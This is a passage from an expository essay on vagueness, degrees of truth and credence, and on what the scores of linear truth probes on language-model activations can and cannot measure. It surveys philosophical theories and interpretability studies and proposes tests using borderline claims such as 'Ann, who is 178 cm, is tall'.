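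*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) uses the argument from action against Smith. By 2014, he had accepted that there are different kinds of degree of belief, but he held that people must combine them into one overall degree. The paper gives an example of two rational people who have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but make different decisions. It concludes that we should not combine the different kinds.

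We can construct such a case from the table above. Two coaches both believe to degree 0.5 that Ann is tall. One knows she is 178 cm, and the other thinks she is either 165 cm or 190 cm. If someone offers to measure Ann for a small fee, only the second coach has a reason to pay.

Smith could reply that the coaches assign different probabilities to Ann's possible heights, and that his theory already includes these probabilities. That seems right, so the example doesn't refute his formula. But it weakens his reason for wanting a single number, which was that one number would capture how a person tends to act.

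### Whose degrees of truth?

Keefe's main objection is to the formula itself. Suppose Bob and Cam are both looking at Tek and know exactly how tall he is. Bob applies the word "tall" more generously, so he is a little more inclined to call Tek tall, and it would be natural to say that he believes more strongly that Tek is tall. But the formula requires both men's degree of belief to equal the claim's actual degree of truth, so they cannot differ and neither can be wrong.

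One could object that ordinary probability has the same feature, since whether a crisp claim is true in a given world is also objective. Keefe answers that people still differ in how likely they think each world is. Once Bob and Cam know Tek's height, they also agree on how likely each world is, so nothing subjective is left in the calculation.

She suggests that a better formula would use the degree to which the *person* judges the claim to be true in each world. If Bob's degree for Tek is 0.6 and Cam's is 0.4, their beliefs can differ as they should. This repair makes the theory less ambitious, because the formula would explain how to combine judgments about borderline cases with uncertainty about the facts, but would not explain the judgments themselves. A truth probe would also need the repaired version, because it could only detect how the model applies "tall" to 178 cm, whether or not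 the model applies it correctly.

Keefe also considers treating Smith's formula as an idealisation, but doesn't find much use for it. The formula mixes a person's probabilities with objective degrees of truth, so it would neither predict what the person does nor describe what the words mean.

### Keefe's alternative

Keefe thinks we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to tell us what people believe about borderline cases. When someone asks whether a borderline tall man is tall, we might answer that we don't know, that he neither is nor isn't, or that he is "tallish". Sometimes we partly believe that he is tall or don't believe it at all, and we only occasionally believe it to a fairly exact degree.

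Many theories of vagueness, including supervaluationism, could allow this variety. Supervaluationism also counts "it is red or orange" as true of a patch on the border between the two colours, which fits our strong inclination to agree. On Smith's view, this sentence can't be truer than the truer of its halves, so we should only partly believe it.

A supervaluationist can still calculate the share of precisifications on which a claim is true. Keefe treats this share as a tool that may sometimes help model or adjust people's beliefs. She denies that it is a degree of truth and doesn't expect it to match people's psychological states in any uniform way.

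Her account fits the untidy way people respond to borderline cases, but it makes few predictions about them. It does suggest a reason for caution about truth probes, which return a number for every sentence, even sentences in which a person would have no exact degree of belief. The precision of that number may therefore come from the probe rather than from anything in the model like a belief.

### Uncertainty about degrees of truth

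In *Fuzzy Epistemicism* (2010), MacFarlane argues that even someone who accepts a form of epistemicism, which explains vagueness by hidden facts about where words apply, has good reasons to accept degrees of truth. Philosophers often assume that if either hidden facts or degrees of truth explain vagueness, we don't need the other.

He points out that degree theories have hidden boundaries too. On our simple scale, "tall" becomes completely true at exactly 188 cm. Any such theory has a boundary between the shortest person who is tall to degree 1 and the tallest person who is tall to a lower degree, and we can't know where it is. Truth-value gaps don't help, since there would still be an unknowable boundary between the people we can truly call tall and everyone else. MacFarlane concludes that epistemicism seems objectionable because of its hidden boundaries, rather than its claim that every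 statement is either true or false.

If so, someone could know Ann's height and still be unsure how true it is that she is tall. Suppose they give equal credence to the three scales on which she is tall to degrees 0.65, 0.5 and 0.4. The expected degree is about 0.52 and the variance about 0.01. Measuring Ann again would not reduce this variance, because the variance comes entirely from uncertainty about the scale. Smith would not call this uncertainty, because he thinks no single scale is the correct one.

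### Lawry's two numbers

Lawry averages two probabilities to get a degree of truth, and he keeps both to separate uncertainty from borderline status. He calls the probability that a claim is clearly true the *lower* belief, and the probability that it is not clearly false the *upper* belief. The gap between them is the probability that the claim is borderline.

If Ann is certainly a borderline case, "Ann is tall" has a lower belief of 0 and an upper belief of 1. If she is equally likely to be clearly tall or clearly not tall, both beliefs are 0.5. The midpoint is 0.5 in both cases, but the gap between the lower and upper beliefs is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

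Lawry calls the midpoint the degree of truth, although he admits that the name is partly misleading because the number measures belief. The midpoint equals Smith's expected degree of truth if there are only three degrees of truth and borderline claims count as half true.

Lawry can also reproduce Smith's number for Frank. Suppose that Frank is certainly a borderline case if he has 37 hairs. If he has 18, there is a 60% chance that this counts as clearly bald and a 40% chance that it is borderline. The lower belief that Frank is bald is 0.2 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.38, and the upper belief is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. The midpoint is 0.59, as before, and the gap of 0.42 is the probability that Frank is a borderline case.

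The 60% in this example measures uncertainty about the word "bald", while the chances of the hair counts measure uncertainty about Frank. Lawry uses probabilities for both. He argues that uncertainty about words is unavoidable, because we learn them from how other people use them and no authority decides where they apply. He thinks people deciding what to say find it useful to act *as if* the language had a correct interpretation, but this doesn't commit him to hidden facts about meaning.

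Lawry's lower belief resembles Field's degree of belief, the probability that a claim is determinately true, but the two can differ for compound sentences. In the version of Lawry's framework that uses Kleene's logic, "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" is borderline whenever Ann is a borderline case of "tall". Someone certain that she is a borderline case therefore has a lower belief of 0 in the sentence, while Field gives it a degree of belief of 1.

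Lawry's pairs don't require Kleene's logic, though. He also develops a supervaluationist version, in which this sentence is always clearly true. His *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* shows that Kleene's models are closely related to a subclass of the supervaluationist ones.

Lawry thinks there is too little evidence to decide which version describes ordinary language better. He cites an experiment in which the philosopher David Ripley showed people a circle and a square at various distances from each other and asked how far they agreed that the circle "is near the square and it isn't near the square". Some evidence suggested that people were more willing to accept this contradiction in borderline cases, which would favour Kleene's logic, but Lawry considers the results somewhat inconclusive.

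## How a linear probe produces its score

The calculation behind a truth probe's score uses the positions of the training statements' activations and the labels that people gave those statements, so a middling score depends partly on the training set. The score could in principle be a credence, a degree of truth or an expected degree of truth, but the calculation uses none of these concepts.

### From activation to score

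To build the simplest probe, researchers average the activations of the true training statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting list of numbers is the probe's direction. They compute a new statement's projection by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the list and adding up the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, measured from the centre of the training data. If the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones average (−2, −1), the direction is (4, 2). A statement with activations (0.5, −0.5) has a projection of (4 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.5) = 1. The sigmoid turns this into a score, with *e* standing for the number 2.718…:

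score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−projection))

A projection of 1 becomes 0.73, −1 becomes 0.27 and 4 becomes 0.98.

If we doubled both numbers in the direction, it would still point the same way, but the statement's projection would rise to 2 and its score to 0.88. The direction's length therefore affects how extreme the scores are, but not which statements the probe classifies as true.

A logistic probe has the same form, but its training starts from an arbitrary direction and adjusts it in small steps so that the scores fit the labels better. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train each probe this way for 1,000 steps.

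Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain that if another feature varies among the statements, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, a logistic probe may tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference. They compared the methods by adding each direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words and measuring how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions found from statements about cities, the difference of means had an effect of 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

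Probes that agree on clear cases can disagree on the cases in between. Suppose the true statements are at (2, 0) and the false ones at (−2, 0). Each of these statements gets the same score with the direction (1, 0) as with (1, 1). But a new statement at (0, 1) scores 0.5 with the first direction and 0.73 with the second.

### How the training set's spread changes the score

The effect of the other training statements is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose there are equal numbers of true and false statements, with the true ones following a bell curve centred on +2 and the false ones a bell curve centred on −2. A new statement is at 0.25, slightly on the true side.

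Marks and Tegmark use a version of the difference-of-means probe that corrects for how widely each class spreads around its average. In one dimension, the correction divides by the variance:

number passed to the sigmoid = (distance between the averages × position) ÷ variance

| Variance of each class | Number passed to the sigmoid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4 × 0.25) ÷ 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (4 × 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 0.56 |

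The heights of the two bell curves explain these scores. If the variance is 1, the curve for true statements is 2.72 times as high at 0.25 as the curve for false ones, so 2.72/3.72, or 73%, of the training statements at that position are true. If the variance is 4, the curves are wider and overlap more. The curve for true statements is then 1.28 times as high, and 56% of the statements at that position are true.

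Each score is correct as a frequency within its own training set. The model and the new statement's activations are the same in both cases, so neither the model's confidence nor how true the statement is can explain the difference between 0.73 and 0.56.

The mix of labels matters too. If 80% of the training statements were true, the first frequency would rise from 73% to 92%. Researchers usually avoid this by training on equal numbers of true and false statements. They also have to decide whether to correct for spread. Without the correction, the statement would score 0.73 in both cases. Marks and Tegmark make the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements.

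### What training aims at

Training a logistic probe usually means minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for scores that are far from the labels. The penalty is −ln(score) for a statement labelled true and −ln(1 − score) for one labelled false, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a score of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the label is "true" and 2.30 if it is "false".

Suppose ten training statements have almost identical activations, and seven of them are labeled "true". The probe has to give all ten almost the same score.

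| Score given to all ten | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |

The best score is 0.7, the share of the ten labeled "true". This holds for any share *q*, because the average penalty, −*q* ln(score) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − score), is lowest when the score equals *q*. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the same property in forecasting competitions. This kind of penalty gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. But a probe is trained to forecast labels, so its 0.7 is an estimate of how often people would label such statements "true". The estimate is only approximate, because a linear probe has to fit one S-shaped curve to all the training statements.

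Researchers could use graded labels instead. If people judged each of the ten statements to be true to degree 0.7, the researchers could put 0.7 into the same formula in place of 1 or 0. The best score would then be the average label, which is again 0.7. Seven "true" and three "false" labels would therefore train the probe to give the same score as ten labels of 0.7, and someone who saw only the finished probe could not tell which labels had produced it.

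Whether the average is the best compromise between several estimates depends on the penalty. Hess and Levine compare two ways of measuring how far a single number is from several estimates. For the estimates 0.5 and 0.9, the measure that corresponds to cross-entropy is smallest at their average, 0.7. Swapping the single number and the estimates in the formula moves the minimum to 0.75.

Neither kind of label measures the model's own belief. Suppose a model has learned a popular misconception and treats it as true, but its activations also mark the claim as something people often get wrong. Training a probe on correct labels would tend to make it use that mark and give the claim a low score. The probe would then classify claims more accurately but be a worse measure of what the model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad similarly argue that existing probes may pick up researchers' labelling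 choices instead of what the model has learned.

### The gap in the middle of the training data

Frequencies could at least give middling scores a clear meaning if the training data included many statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, but researchers often remove them. For their curated datasets, Marks and Tegmark excluded cities that shared a name with another listed city, and deleted Spanish words with several reasonable translations. They also adapted CommonClaim, a dataset of machine-written statements that people had labelled true, false or neither, by keeping only those labelled unanimously as true or as false.

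This is a sensible way to find a truth direction, but scores in the middle of the scale are extrapolations. Suppose all the true training statements are at +2 and all the false ones at −2. The probe multiplies a statement's position by a weight before applying the sigmoid.

| Weight | Score at +2 | Score at 0.25 | Average penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
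| 16 | almost exactly 1 | 0.98 | almost exactly 0 |

All three weights fit the training statements very well, but they give very different scores at 0.25. A larger weight always reduces the penalty a little more, so the data don't determine where training should stop.

This can easily happen with real probes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on 1,116 statements about cities, using activations with 4,096 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than statements, a linear boundary can almost always perfectly separate the statements labeled true from those labeled false, however the labels are assigned. The steepness of the curve then depends on the training settings. They stopped after 1,000 steps and used weight decay, which keeps the numbers in the direction small. Other reasonable settings could have given the same verdicts but different intermediate scores.

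### Training a probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to train a probe without labeling any statements as true or false. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" statements from the activation of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe would not simply detect which of the two words a statement contained.

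The training penalty has two parts:

- **Consistency:** (score for "Yes" + score for "No" − 1)²
- **Confidence:** (the smaller of the two scores)²

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

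The consistency part requires the two scores to add up to 1. Credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, but so do fuzzy degrees of truth and Lewis's shares of precisifications, so meeting the requirement is not evidence for one of these readings over another. The requirement does conflict with Field's account, on which someone might believe "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" and its negation each to a degree of only 0.05.

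Without the confidence part, a probe could avoid all penalties by giving every statement 0.5. The confidence part adds a penalty of 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the reason for those scores, so the penalty is the same for whether a person of 178 cm is tall and whether a fair coin landed heads. Hess and Levine describe this part as a measure of indecisiveness, and they count a 50% belief that a coin will land heads as perfectly coherent.

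Changing the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.16. Training therefore favours directions that score one answer above the other, even for questions where neither answer is better supported. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that the confidence part penalises equal scores of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues say one can also interpret the confidence part as the law of excluded middle, which they state as the rule that every statement must be either true or false. Fine accepts the law but rejects that rule, since he allows truth-value gaps. The distinction matters little for the questions Burns and colleagues had in mind, such as "Are cats mammals?", because these have well-defined answers.

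The final score for a question is the average of the score for "Yes" and 1 minus the score for "No". The last three rows of the table all have a final score of 0.5, although one comes from two middling scores, one from two very low scores, and one from two very high scores, which support opposite answers. A final score near 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without both original scores.

The method classified statements fairly well, with an average accuracy of 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. But a direction that satisfies the training penalty need not represent truth. The *Cluster-norm* paper points out that at least two directions may satisfy it, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) finds that such probes can pick up other prominent features of a text instead.

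### Calibration needs an answer

Calibration can show whether scores can be read as probabilities. If a probe gives 0.7 to 100 crisp statements and about 70 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stress that passing a raw score through a sigmoid does not make it calibrated. Researchers can adjust the scores afterwards using more labelled statements, which changes the scores but usually keeps their order.

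Good calibration still wouldn't show that the scores measure the model's confidence. If half the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that gives every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't depend on the model. In the one-dimensional example, 0.73 and 0.56 were both calibrated scores for the same activations.

We cannot check a probe's calibration on borderline claims. Suppose 100 adults are all exactly 180 cm and, for each of them, a probe gives 0.6 to the claim that the person is tall. To test its calibration, we would have to count how many of them are tall. An epistemicist would say that, since they are all the same height, either all of them are tall or none are, but that we can't know which. On Machina's theory, each claim might be true to degree 0.6, so there is no number of true claims to compare with the score. On Fine's theory, none of the claims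 is either true or false.

We could instead ask 100 people whether someone of 180 cm is tall. If 60 said yes, the score would match how people use the word. That would be useful to know about the speakers, but it would not tell us how confident the model is or how true the claim is.

### When a score counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for treating a representation inside a language model as a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

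The first is accuracy. The probe's readings should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the readings are credences, Herrmann and Levinstein would measure their accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their actual credences. Measuring accuracy requires claims with settled answers, so they exclude claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". The test must exclude borderline claims for the same reason.

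They also suggest testing calibration with claims that a model could not reasonably believe or disbelieve, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". This is a good example of uncertainty without vagueness. The claim is precise, apart from doubts about what counts as a star in the galaxy, but even a well-informed model should have a credence of about 0.5 in it.

Coherence requires degrees of belief to follow the rules of probability and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the accuracy of an earlier probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on a dataset of common facts when the test included sentences with "not". If grammar can change the score of a simple statement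 this much, it is hard to treat the score as the model's degree of belief in the statement's content.

The uniformity condition requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and observing whether the output changes, as Marks and Tegmark did with the Spanish words. A probe can separate statements even if the model doesn't meet the use condition, because a later layer may discard the information the probe found. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a common type of network.

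These requirements set a much higher standard than classification accuracy, but they were not designed to separate credence from degree of truth. Lewis's degrees of truth would be coherent too. A model could represent them in the same way for "tall", "bald" and "rich", and use them when choosing its words. Accuracy tests wouldn't distinguish the two either, because a crisp claim known to be true should score near 1 on both readings.

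### Where truth directions come from

Language models are not explicitly trained to label statements as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that models have a truth direction because it helps them predict text, since false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the event mentions with a definite label described something that had not happened. Two such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that can detect a false statement may therefore predict the next statement better.

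They tested the idea on very small networks. Each training text had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France" followed by "Paris". Either both attributes were correct or both were chosen at random. In one setting, where 99% of the texts were correct, the network memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but its activations began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500.

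In the simplest network, the separation comes from comparing the attribute in memory with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two representations cancel out, leaving a shorter activation vector. The network then rescales the vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect.

Results from Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, give the account some support. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after false ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations after false sentences tended to raise that probability. But Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one.

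If the mechanism is roughly right, "true" in such a network means something like "matches the attribute that usually goes with this subject in the training data". This meaning fits claims about capitals and nationalities. But the network has stored no usual attribute for an invented Ann, and "tall" is not the single correct completion for a person of 178 cm. A model might represent degrees of tallness along the same direction, but this theory gives no particular reason to expect it.

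### When a crisp claim looks uncertain

Poulis and colleagues show how a truth direction can fail even when every claim is definitely true or false. They measure performance by the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes reversed the answers for sentences with "not", treating true ones as false. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

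Counting caused more lasting difficulties. One task asked whether exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities achieved 0.57 on these longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists achieved 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained more information about the answer than the first probe used. When the first probe gives a counting claim a middling score, the direction it uses may be the cause.

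Results on harder arithmetic are more ambiguous. A probe trained on calculations with two operations achieved less than 0.65 on calculations with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". In projections of the activations, true and false statements were increasingly mixed. The model may not have computed the answer, or it may represent the answer in a way that a linear probe can't detect. In either case, cross-entropy favors middling scores wherever the labels are mixed.

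The score also depends on the wording around the statement. When Poulis and colleagues added a question asking whether the statement was correct, the best directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones in some layers. In those layers, a probe trained without the question would measure mostly unrelated information once the question was added, and might give a middling score to a fact that is well encoded in the model.

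### Other sources of middling scores

Some statements may score differently because their wording is more plausible. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to a text correlated strongly with its truth in some datasets, at 0.85 for statements about cities. For versions with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. So truth directions capture more than plausibility, but plausibility may still affect a particular probe's scores. "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" could get a different score from a reworded version just because one wording is more common.

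The underlying scale is a more serious problem for vague claims. Marks and Tegmark also observed that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers along a line, although the distances are uneven. The gap between one and ten is considerably larger than the gap between fifty and sixty. If a truth probe's direction leaned slightly towards number size, its scores would rise with any height in the sentence. Suppose each extra centimetre added 0.1 to the projection, and 178 cm was at the boundary:

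| Height in the sentence | Projection | Score for "is tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 168 cm | −1 | 0.27 |
| 178 cm | 0 | 0.50 |
| 188 cm | 1 | 0.73 |

A probe that detects only the number given for a height could produce a score that rises smoothly with height. This would look like the gradual increase in the truth of "tall" that fuzzy theories lead us to expect, so a smooth rise is not enough to show that a probe measures degrees of truth.

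Disagreement among labellers can also produce middling scores if researchers keep it in the training data. If six out of ten people label a kind of statement "true", cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probe gives such statements a score of 0.6. Labellers may disagree because some of them don't know the fact, or because a word is vague. CommonClaim includes the false statement that platypuses are not venomous, which people who had never heard of platypus venom might easily label "true". People who disagree about whether 178 cm is tall may all have the same information. The share of "true" labels could be 0.6 in both cases, and training would then push the probe towards the same score.

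Missing information doesn't reliably lead to a middling score either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned where Staakess is, so a probe that measured credence should rarely have classified such statements confidently as true or false. But probes with a single axis from false to true often did.

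## Tests that separate degree of truth from degree of belief

A single middling score can come from a missing fact, a vague word or a poor probe, so a test has to change the text and see how the score changes. Two useful ways to do this are to state the missing fact and to build compound sentences for which the theories predict different numbers.

### Supplying the missing fact

Suppose Ann plays on a volleyball team in which half the players are 178 cm and half are 188 cm. Someone who knows only this should have a credence of 0.5 that she is over 180 cm. If they then read that she is 178 cm, their credence should drop to 0.

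The result should be different for "Ann is tall." On the earlier scale from 168 cm to 188 cm, the sentence is true to degree 0.5 if she is 178 cm and to degree 1 if she is 188 cm. If these two heights are equally likely before we learn her height, the expected degree of truth is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.75. Once we know that she is 178 cm, it drops to 0.5, and nothing else we learn about her changes it.

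This gives the following predictions for a probe:

| What the score measures | "Over 180 cm", height missing | "Over 180 cm", 178 cm given | "Tall", height missing | "Tall", 178 cm given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, with a known line for "tall" at 180 cm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credence, with an unknown line between 168 cm and 188 cm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Expected degree of truth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
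| Field's degree of belief | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The table has no row for the degree of truth, because that depends on Ann's actual height, which the model doesn't have in two of the four columns. Field's row assumes that 178 cm is certainly a borderline height and that 188 cm is clearly tall.

In the first row, all the doubt is about Ann's height, not the word "tall", so stating her height removes the doubt. Field's row has the same numbers for a different reason. Adding "not" separates the two rows. "Ann, who is 178 cm, is not tall" should get 1 if there is a known line at 180 cm, but 0 on Field's view, because she is neither determinately tall nor determinately not tall.

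The idea behind this test is more than a century old. Burnett and Sutton (2020), in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, credit the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with observing that learning a borderline person's exact height does not settle whether they are tall. In a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate "habits of language", not to the interpreter's ignorance.

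Epistemicists disagree with Peirce about the cause but expect the same scores, as the second and third rows show. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, explain why with heaps of sand. Suppose there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap. A pile with one grain fewer looks the same, so nobody can tell by looking which side of the boundary either pile is on. Similarly, the sentence "Ann is 178 cm" gives her height but not the cutoff for "tall".

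If the score for "Ann is tall" stays in the middle after the text gives Ann's height, we have evidence that the doubt comes from the word "tall". We still don't know whether the word has a hidden boundary.

A score that did not stay in the middle would be more informative. Suppose an experimenter raises the stated height in steps of 1 cm, and the score for "tall" jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at 176 cm. The model might have a sharp line for "tall", or a very steep sigmoid might have turned a gradual change into a jump. To distinguish these, the experimenter should compare the result with the scores for "over 175 cm" at the same heights. If "tall" has a gradual boundary and "over 175 cm" a sharp one, the projections for "tall" should change more slowly.

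### What happens when context is added

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether probes respond to added facts. It tested probes on claims that followed related sentences, using Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which are now several generations old.

One of their datasets consists of school science questions. One asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. They support the answer "December" and count against "June".

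The table shows average scores for two logistic probes on Llama-2-7B. One learned from examples without premises, and the other from examples with premises.

| Training examples | Answer supported by the premises | No premises | Answer contradicted by the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| With premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

This is roughly what we would hope to see for crisp claims. Relevant facts move the scores towards the ends of the scale, even when the probe was trained without premises. The figure of 0.50 is less informative, because it is an average over many answers and Schouten and colleagues centred the activations before training. Some individual answers may have scored close to 0 or 1 without any premises.

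Irrelevant text is a bigger problem. Schouten and colleagues also replaced the premises with unrelated statements or strings of random characters. For the probe trained without premises, random characters changed the scores about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated statements about 90% as much. Training with premises reduced these figures to 50–60%.

These figures are average sizes of change, regardless of direction, so increases and decreases caused by irrelevant text can partly cancel out when we average scores over many examples. But because of them, a single before-and-after comparison is almost worthless. If the score for "Ann is tall" falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when we add her height, we can't tell whether her height caused the drop. A good control would be to add "Ann's locker is number 178" instead. It contains the same number and mentions the same person, but has no bearing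 on whether she is tall.

The model might also not fully accept the added fact. When the text described the premises as incorrect, the first probe's scores still averaged 0.59 for answers that the premises would have supported and 0.41 for those they would have contradicted, so denying a premise apparently did not fully cancel its effect. If a model only half accepts that Ann is 178 cm, the remaining doubt about her height could look like vagueness. The test therefore also needs the crisp claim "Ann is over 180 cm", whose score should drop to about 0 in the same text. If it doesn't, the score for "tall" isn't worth interpreting.

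Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for the premises in Llama-2-13B towards the false side of the truth direction. Scores for the supported answers fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and scores for the contradicted answers rose. So the position of an earlier statement along the truth direction partly determines the position of a later one.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found less interference from context in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model multiple-choice exam questions after five worked examples. Probes trained on plain factual statements did almost equally well whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong. The probes could also classify answers that depended on a passage in the prompt. The tasks and measures differed from Schouten and colleagues', so we can't conclude that the problem is gone in newer models.

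Both studies support the prediction that scores for crisp claims move when a relevant fact appears. Neither supplied the missing fact for a borderline claim, so the prediction for vague claims remains untested.

### Predictions for compound sentences

The second test uses compound sentences. In the table, Ann is 178 cm, one coin is borderline shiny, another is borderline old, and Tek is slightly taller than Tim. We know all the relevant facts about these people and coins. In the last column, we assume that every simple claim is certainly borderline.

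| Sentence | Fuzzy degree of truth | Credence, or share of admissible lines | Field's degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is tall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann is not tall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin A is shiny and coin B is old | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ann is tall and Ann is not tall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann is tall or Ann is not tall | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim and Tek are both tall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tim is tall and Tek is not | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

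"Not" by itself can't separate the first two columns, because in both the value for "not tall" is 1 minus the value for "tall". Ann is also a poor choice for testing whether a probe handles "not" at all, because a probe that ignored the word would still give both sentences about her the correct value, 0.5. Ben would be a better choice, because he should get 0.75 for "tall" and 0.25 for "not tall".

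Field's view makes the unusual prediction that a borderline claim and its negation will both get low scores. But a probe might also score both low because its boundary is slightly misplaced for this type of sentence. To check, we could test a claim that isn't vague, such as "the coin landed heads", when nobody has seen the coin. Even on Field's view, the scores for that claim and its negation should add up to 1.

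The exact numbers for "and" depend on the probe's steepness. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a projection of about −1.1. If we halved the length of the probe's direction, the projection would be −0.55 and the score would rise to 0.37, while a score of 0.5 would stay the same. A score of 0.37 for the shiny and old coins would then be about halfway between the two predictions, so it wouldn't favor either one.

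Comparing the order of the scores is safer. On the fuzzy view, "A is shiny and B is old" should score the same as each of its halves, but on the probabilistic view it should score lower than both if the standards for "shiny" and "old" vary independently.

We can avoid assuming independence by testing "A is shiny and B is not old" as well as "A is shiny and B is old". Under the rules of probability, their values must add up to 0.5, the value for "A is shiny", so at least one must be 0.25 or lower, however the standards for "shiny" and "old" are linked. If neither scores lower than "A is shiny", that counts against the probabilistic view.

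The last two sentences in the table, about Tim and Tek, allow a similar comparison. Their wording is almost the same, so differences in length or vocabulary should affect this comparison less.

None of these sentences can distinguish credence from a share of admissible lines. If an epistemicist's probabilities for where the line is match Lewis's weights for the same lines, the two theories agree on the number for each compound sentence.

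### Where people draw the line

Philosophers have often relied on their own intuitions about sentences like these, but a few researchers have asked other people. Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson (1999) gave questionnaires to 652 Italian students, asking some for the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall and others for the greatest height at which it is false.

*Vagueness, Logic and Use* (Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, 2011) reproduces some of the results. In one study, the average answers were 179.6 cm for "true" and 164.1 cm for "false", a gap of about 15 cm. There were similar gaps for "old" and for "long" as applied to films.

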